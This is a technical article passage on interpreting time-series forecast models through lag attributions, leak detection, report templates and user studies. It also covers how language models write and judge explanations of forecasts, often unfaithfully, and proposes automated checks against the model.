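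Adding correlated inputs is unlikely to make a stock-price model easier to interpret. *The Interpretability of LSTM Models for Predicting Oil Company Stocks* (2022) describes an LSTM trained on several sets of inputs related to oil shares, including the prices of crude oil and gold and the value of the dollar. Adding a correlated input did not improve the model's interpretability. This makes sense, since each such input gives the network another way to encode information it already has.

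### When the scores drift

Markets go through regimes, which are periods with different behaviour, such as a calm year or a crash. When the ranking of lags changes from month to month, analysts need to rule out more ordinary explanations before concluding that the market has entered a new regime.

The scores may have changed because the price level moved. If the prices in the running example were 100 higher, at 198, 201 and 204, and the reference stayed at 100, the scores would rise from +2.4, +0.3 and −0.2 to +62.4, +30.3 and +9.8. The model, the pattern in the window and the predicted change of −1.5 would all stay the same. A similar effect may explain why the closing price had mostly positive SHAP values in Salonen's test years. Salonen interprets them as a persistence effect, but they could also arise if the index was above the average of the background data. Scores based on price changes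 don't drift for this reason.

A fixed nonlinear network can also give different scores because recent data are unusual. Wildi and Hadji Misheva treat changes in a network's slopes as a possible sign of changes in the market. In their Bitcoin networks, the slopes were nearly constant over time, with small fluctuations that were almost the same for all six lags. When the slope for lag 6 was unusually weak, the average return the next day was −0.51%, compared with +0.14% over all days.

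That could be a useful warning signal, but the evidence is thin. The share of days followed by a rise hardly differed, at 51.1% and 52.2%. There were roughly 180 weak-slope days, and Bitcoin often moves by several per cent a day, so the gap in average returns isn't far outside what chance could produce. The networks' weights stayed fixed during the test, so the slopes could change only because the last six returns did. A weak slope may just reflect very large recent moves, since this type of network responds less to extreme inputs.

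Retraining adds sampling noise. If daily changes are completely unpredictable and an analyst re-estimates the effect of the latest change every quarter from about 60 days of data, the estimate has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{60}$, or 0.13. It can therefore go from −0.2 in one quarter to +0.2 in the next, which in the running example would turn a predicted partial reversal into predicted momentum. With a year of data, the standard error is 0.06. A real change of regime should produce a shift larger than this noise, and a model that adapts to it should forecast later data better than one that doesn't. The choice of reference can also affect comparisons between regimes, as Chen and Chen found.

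Rising errors in a crisis are equally ambiguous. Yachou and colleagues report that their model's average error rose from 2.9% before the COVID-19 crash to 4.8% during it. Daily moves were much larger in the crash, so the error of a persistence forecast must have risen too, and only the ratio of the two errors would show whether the model had become worse. The training data also cover the first 80% of the period from 2010 to 2025, which includes March 2020, so these may not be errors on new data.

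### Volatility, where there is more to predict

Large price moves tend to follow large moves, even when their direction is unpredictable. Volatility, the typical size of a move, is therefore a more promising target for lag attributions. In *Interpretability of Financial Machine Learning Models*, de la Borbolla Monge, O'Connor and colleagues forecast the next month's volatility of the S&P 500 from recent volatility and returns, interest rates and other economic data. They compared linear regression, a GRU and relevance-based prediction, whose forecast is an average of past outcomes weighted toward months that resemble the present one. They also tested a GRU first trained on artificial data from a linear regression.

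| Model | R², trained once, tested on 2014–2025 | R², retrained yearly, tested on 1996–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Relevance-based prediction, many combinations of inputs | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| GRU | −0.05 | −54.4 |
| GRU with artificial data first | −0.12 | −1.35 |

The simpler models did somewhat better than always predicting the average, but persistence would be a tougher comparison. If neighbouring months have an autocorrelation of ρ, the R² of persistence is about 2ρ − 1, so an autocorrelation of 0.61 would match the best result in the first column. The GRUs did worse than predicting the average in both tests. With about 26,000 parameters and some 300 monthly observations, they had far too little data.

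To explain the GRUs, de la Borbolla Monge and colleagues raised one lag of one input by a tenth of its standard deviation and recorded the effect on the forecast. In the GRU that started with artificial data, the latest month's volatility had the largest effect, and the effect declined almost steadily going back through the 18-month window. Most economic inputs had their largest effect at a lag of a few months, which fits the idea that they act slowly. The pattern was similar in the training and test data, which the researchers take as a good sign for the model's ability to generalise.

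However, this GRU had a negative R² in both tests, so forecasts still need checking even when the pattern of lags looks sensible. The pattern may come partly from the artificial data, because the regression that generated them already used recent volatility. In the ordinary GRU, the effects were much larger and swung back and forth between neighbouring lags, a possible sign of overfitting. Yet in the test with a single training period, the ordinary GRU forecast slightly better than the one with the sensible-looking pattern.

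Relevance-based prediction instead explains a volatility forecast by listing the similar past months that contributed most to it. This list may be easier to judge than a score for each lag, and it comes from the model with the best results.

### What attribution is good for in finance

Attribution can still be useful to a bank or a fund. People may act on a model's forecasts even if it has no skill, so someone has to find out how it makes them. Freeborough notes that finance needs explanations partly to discover whether a model has overfitted or learned patterns that don't exist. A correct description of the model serves that purpose.

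Attribution can be very good at finding data leaks, in which information from the future gets into the inputs by mistake. Suppose someone adds a smoothed price to the three lags, calculated as the average of yesterday's, today's and tomorrow's prices. A model can then recover tomorrow's price exactly:

$$3 \times \text{smoothed price} - \text{lag 1} - \text{lag 2}.$$

If tomorrow's price is 104.5, the smoothed price is 103.17 and the formula gives 309.5 − 104 − 101 = 104.5. With a reference of 100, the smoothed price scores +9.5, lag 1 scores −4 and lag 2 scores −1. A reviewer who expects lag 1 to dominate will see at once that its score is negative and that the smoothed price, supposedly a minor input, has the largest score. The perfect accuracy also suggests a problem, but the attribution shows which column to investigate.

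Leaks that affect every lag are harder to spot this way. Freeborough removed the trend from the S&P 500 data with a method that smooths each value using its neighbours on both sides. If the smoothing covered the whole series at once, every input contained a little information about later prices. The lag scores could still look normal, so a reviewer also has to read the code that prepares the data.

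Arsenault and colleagues describe several groups who need explanations, including investors, board members, auditors, and risk managers looking for hidden weaknesses. A model-risk reviewer could use attributions to check whether a model that supposedly reads 60 days really uses them, or to find out why a forecast changed sharply overnight. A faulty price in the data feed would show up as a large score for one lag. Scores can also help justify simplifying a model. If removing the five economic series from Salonen's LSTM and retraining it didn't increase the error, there would be little reason to keep collecting those series.

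Lag numbers often aren't the best format for these readers. Arsenault and colleagues suggest grouping inputs into themes that a portfolio manager would recognise, such as momentum and volatility. Such grouping solves much of the interchangeability problem, as scoring blocks of lags does. In the running example, "recent rises lower the forecast by 1.5" is shorter and safer than a ranking of three prices.

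### Which limits apply to other series

Electricity load, like a stock price, is close to its previous value. Equally accurate models can therefore give different attribution scores to neighboring lags, such as the loads at 13:00 and 14:00. If a model forecasts the load itself rather than its change, the scores also mix the usual level of demand with the predicted change.

Unlike in stock prices, some distant lags in electricity demand have a real meaning. People get up, go to work and cook at similar times each day, so the values 24 and 168 hours earlier carry information that the latest hour doesn't, as in the daily pattern in the Darts model for Zurich. Such a pattern can be tested, because a model that ignores the same hour yesterday should forecast the morning peak badly.

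The first step is still to check the model's skill, but the baseline is now seasonal persistence, such as the load at the same hour last week. That hour is also the natural reference for measuring changes. If the forecast is expressed as "three per cent above last Tuesday at 08:00", the explanation leaves out the daily routine, so the scores can show what is different about today.

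## Reporting the explanation and checking that readers understand it

Most people who use a forecast never see the scores or tests behind its explanation. They read only a few sentences describing the explanation, which can mislead them even when every score is correct.

### A bad report and a good one

Here is a bad report of the running example:

> The latest value accounts for 96% of the forecast. It shows strong upward momentum, so the series should keep rising. If the latest value had been lower, the next value would have been lower too.

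The 96% comes from dividing lag 1's score of 2.4 by 2.5, which is the gap between the forecast and a reference of 100 that is missing from the report. With a reference of 102.4, the same calculation gives 960%, so it's better to give scores in the units of the forecast. The second sentence is wrong, because the model predicts a fall from 104 to 102.5. The third sentence makes a claim about the real series that the model can't support, and it leaves out how much lower the value would have been and whether the other lags stayed the same.

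A good report is longer, but a reader can check all of it:

> The model forecasts 102.5 for the next step, which is 1.5 below the latest value. The forecast is 2.5 above the assumed long-run mean of 100, mainly because the latest value is high. Relative to a window in which every lag is 100, lag 1 contributes +2.4, lag 2 contributes +0.3 and lag 3 contributes −0.2. If lag 1 had been 100 and lags 2 and 3 had kept their values, the model would have forecast 100.1. This describes the model and doesn't show what the real next value would have been. The scores match the model's formula exactly. Deleting lags in order of their scores changes the forecast faster than deleting them in random order, but no faster than deleting the latest lags first. Nobody has yet compared the model's accuracy with that of repeating the latest value.

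The last sentence admits to a missing test, which is more useful to the reader than silence. As a template, the report looks like this:

1. For [forecast step], [model] forecasts [value], which is [difference] above or below [the latest value or the same time last season].
2. Relative to [reference value], [lag or block of lags] contributes [score], and the others contribute [scores].
3. If [lag] had been [new value] and [the other lags had kept their values, or the later lags had responded], the model would have forecast [value].
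4. The scores come from [method]. They passed [tests], failed [tests] and have not yet faced [tests].
5. On past data, the model's error was [ratio] times that of [the persistence or seasonal forecast].

For a neural network, the second line should also give the range of each score over repeated calculations. If two sensible reference values rank different lags first, as 100 and 104 do in the running example, the report should give that line twice, once for each value.

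### Whether explanations help people

A good way to check whether someone understands an explanation is to ask them what the model would do with a different input. Ma, McAreavey and Liu (2024), in *TSFeatLIME*, did this with 160 people recruited online. Their method makes 1,000 altered copies of a series by swapping blocks of its short-term fluctuations, and runs the forecaster on each copy. It then fits a linear regression to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The explanation is a chart of the regression's coefficients for individual lags or for rolling averages.

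In the study, participants saw a forecast of monthly sales based on the previous 12 months and answered eight questions. A typical question was whether the forecast would go up, stay stable or go down if sales for December 2016 had been higher. Half of the participants saw only a line chart of the sales, while the other half also saw the explanation. Each half contained 40 people with a computer science background and 40 without.

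The explanation helped people without a computer science background (p = 0.021). The test statistic implies that a randomly chosen person who had the explanation would outscore a randomly chosen person who didn't about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. For computer scientists the figure was about 50%, meaning no benefit (p = 0.958). Ma and colleagues conclude that explanations work better for people without the background, but a direct comparison of the two results gives a p-value of about 0.1, so the difference could be chance.

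People in the explanation group also got a short text on how to read the chart after a wrong answer, so the study can't separate the effect of the chart from that of the text. Nearly half of that group said that explanations increased their confidence in AI systems, with similar shares in both backgrounds. The computer scientists therefore reported more confidence without predicting the model any better.

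The lesson that raising the value of a lag with a negative contribution lowers the forecast is true of regression coefficients, but it would be wrong for the attributions in the running example. Lag 3 has an attribution of −0.2 because its value of 98 is below the reference, and raising that value would raise the forecast. A report that uses attributions has to explain this difference or state separately how the forecast responds when a lag's value changes.

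Other user studies are small or ask mainly for opinions. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (2021) compared two common attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, on a forecasting model and found them almost equally understandable. *Evaluating explainability of time series models*, by Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, studied 14 control-room operators at two industrial sites and also tested whether they could predict a model's output. Operators are more like the people who use forecasts than participants recruited online are.

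### Predicting the forecast from its explanation

Language models can turn scores into readable text in seconds, and researchers have looked for ways to grade that text without recruiting people each time. Aksu, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed an early method in *XForecast*. A reader sees the past values and the explanation, then guesses the forecaster's prediction. The explanation is rated higher the closer the guess is to that prediction. The reader was usually GPT-4. In a second version, GPT-4 first wrote code to generate a new series that fitted the explanation, and the reader then guessed the forecast for that series.

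As a control, the researchers tested texts that explained a random forecast instead of the real one. These explanations still improved GPT-4's guesses in 28 of 30 comparisons. On average, they produced about 68% of the real explanations' improvement in the first version of the test and 59% in the second. Much of the benefit therefore didn't depend on information about the forecaster. The texts also summarised the trend and cycles in the past values, which helps in guessing any sensible forecast.

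Even the rest of the improvement doesn't show that an explanation names the right causes, because the writer had seen the forecast and could simply describe it. In the running example, "the forecast is 1.5 below the latest value" would let every reader predict 102.5 exactly without identifying which lags matter. Asking how the forecast would respond to a changed lag, as Ma and colleagues did, is a better test of whether the explanation names the right causes.

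Aksu and colleagues also ran a small study with people, using 20 examples on which both versions of the test agreed. Explanations that the test had rated useful improved people's hand-drawn forecasts by 5%, and the others made the forecasts 11% worse. Using only examples where the two versions agreed probably made the test look more reliable than it would be on ordinary cases.

### When fluent text gets high marks

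Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *From XAI to Stories*, tested what makes a written explanation of a forecast score well. They forecast a French household's weekly electricity use with four models, then had three language models explain the forecasts using eight prompt styles. Only some prompts included SHAP or LIME attribution scores. Two language models then rated the 660 explanations from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance to lay readers, relevance to experts, and helpfulness.

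The choice of language model accounted for between 20% and 50% of the variation in ratings, depending on the criterion. Adding attributions made a significant difference only to relevance for experts, where it accounted for 2% (ω² = 0.02). The average ratings were almost the same with and without them:

| Attributions in the prompt | Accuracy | Lay relevance | Expert relevance | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
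| LIME | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| SHAP | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 |
| None | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 |

Texts from a language model without attributions scored 4.49 for accuracy, even though the model had no measurement of which lags drove the forecast. They scored this high because "accuracy" meant only that the text matched the information in the prompt, and the judges were instructed not to penalise missing information. The score therefore does not show that attributions are unnecessary. All the judges were also language models, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had written some of the texts, including those with the highest average ratings.

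An example in the paper shows what such ratings can miss. The forecast is 175.44 kWh and the reference forecast is 152. The prompt lists five SHAP scores, which add up to 5.35, so they explain a forecast of only 157.35. The remaining 18.09 kWh, more than three quarters of the gap, must come from lags 4 to 7, whose scores the prompt leaves out. The written explanation still calls last week's consumption the strongest factor, with a contribution of about 12 kWh. It also suggests that autumn weather may reduce the need for heating or cooling, although the model has no weather data. (The example may be only an illustration, since its forecast matches that of a real test week with different inputs.)

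A language model given all the attribution scores can still write an unfaithful explanation. In the Leiden University thesis *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models*, Pourghasem (2025) gave a language model the 240 scores for each series and a threshold for calling a score influential. The data were artificial, so the important time steps were known. When a series had no influential steps, the texts scored 5 out of 5 for clarity but only 2.6 for faithfulness, because the language model often described tiny scores as important. When the prompt listed only the influential steps, or stated that there were none, both ratings were 5. Pourghasem rated only 20 series, and the task was classification, but the largest scores can be picked out in the same way for a forecast.

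On real data from phone sensors, the language model made another kind of mistake after Pourghasem added background about the sensors. It sometimes treated a high attribution score as a high sensor reading and explained the prediction by a strong acceleration that might never have happened. Explicitly telling the model not to do this solved the problem.

Readers may not notice such mistakes. Pourghasem asked 12 people to compare the language model's texts with fixed sentences that a program had filled in from the scores, which made them faithful to the scores by construction. Yet the nine non-experts rated the model's fluent texts as significantly more faithful, and participants preferred them in 78% of comparisons. The significance test treated repeated ratings by the same person as independent, so its very small p-value overstates the evidence. Still, the result is a clear reason not to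 use readers' impressions to measure faithfulness.

The problem can be worse when a language model both makes the forecast and explains it. In *TimeLitmus*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models on predictions from past values and a written description of an event, such as a road accident. They changed a factor in the input and checked whether the prediction changed as it should. In the traffic data, most models mentioned the changed factor in over 90% of cases, but their predictions supported those mentions less than 22% of the time. Support required correct predictions both before and after the change, so some failures may come from models that used the factor badly rather than ignoring it.

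Some systems don't try to describe the forecaster. In *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series*, Mundhra, Sato dos Santos and Benedikt (2026) use past analyst reports and outside evidence, such as unemployment figures, to generate commentary on forecasts of the NASDAQ-100 share index. They evaluate the commentary for readability, consistency and persuasiveness, but don't cover how the forecasts are made. Such commentary may be useful background. But however persuasive it is, unemployment can't have driven the forecast if the forecaster's only input is past prices.

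### Checking the text against the model

Having another language model judge the explanation isn't enough. Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *TSQueryBench*, asked six language models to mark descriptions of artificial series as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The models were right between 29% and 72% of the time (guessing would give 33%). The same models wrote numerically correct descriptions only 13% to 38% of the time, so the paper considers judging the more reliable skill. The models were small or old by late 2026 standards, and current ones should make fewer numerical mistakes. But no judge can tell from the text alone how the forecaster would respond to a change in its input.

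Running the forecaster again can settle that. These checks are easy to automate:

1. Compare every number in the text with the value that the analysis software calculated.
2. Check that the reference forecast and the scores add up to the forecast. This would have exposed the missing 18.09 kWh in the household example.
3. Run the model for every what-if statement, including those without numbers. If a text claims that a higher lag 3 would lower the forecast, changing it from 98 to 99 disproves this, because the forecast rises to 102.6.
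4. Compare each cause in the text with the list of inputs. A model that reads the week number but not the temperature may have learned a seasonal pattern, but the text shouldn't present the weather as a measured cause.
5. Swap the scores of two lags in the prompt and generate the text again. If lag 1 gets +0.3 and lag 2 gets +2.4, the new text should name lag 2 as the most influential. If it still names lag 1, the language model is probably relying on its own expectations.
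6. Plant mistakes in a correct text, such as a reversed sign, and see whether the judge lowers its rating.

Most of these checks don't test whether the scores are correct, so the deletion tests still have to come first. The text is safest when software fills in the template and a language model only improves the wording. The checks have to run on the final wording, since a small edit can turn "the model would have forecast" into "sales would have been".

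A test with readers can follow the same approach. One group sees the series and its forecast, and another also sees the report. Both groups predict how the forecast would respond to changes that the report doesn't mention, and rerunning the model gives the correct answers. For the running example, one question should be whether raising lag 3 would raise or lower the forecast. Many readers of the good report above would probably choose "lower" because lag 3's score is −0.2. If they do, the report needs another sentence: "Lag 3 has a negative score because it is below 100, but raising it by 1 would raise the forecast by 0.1."
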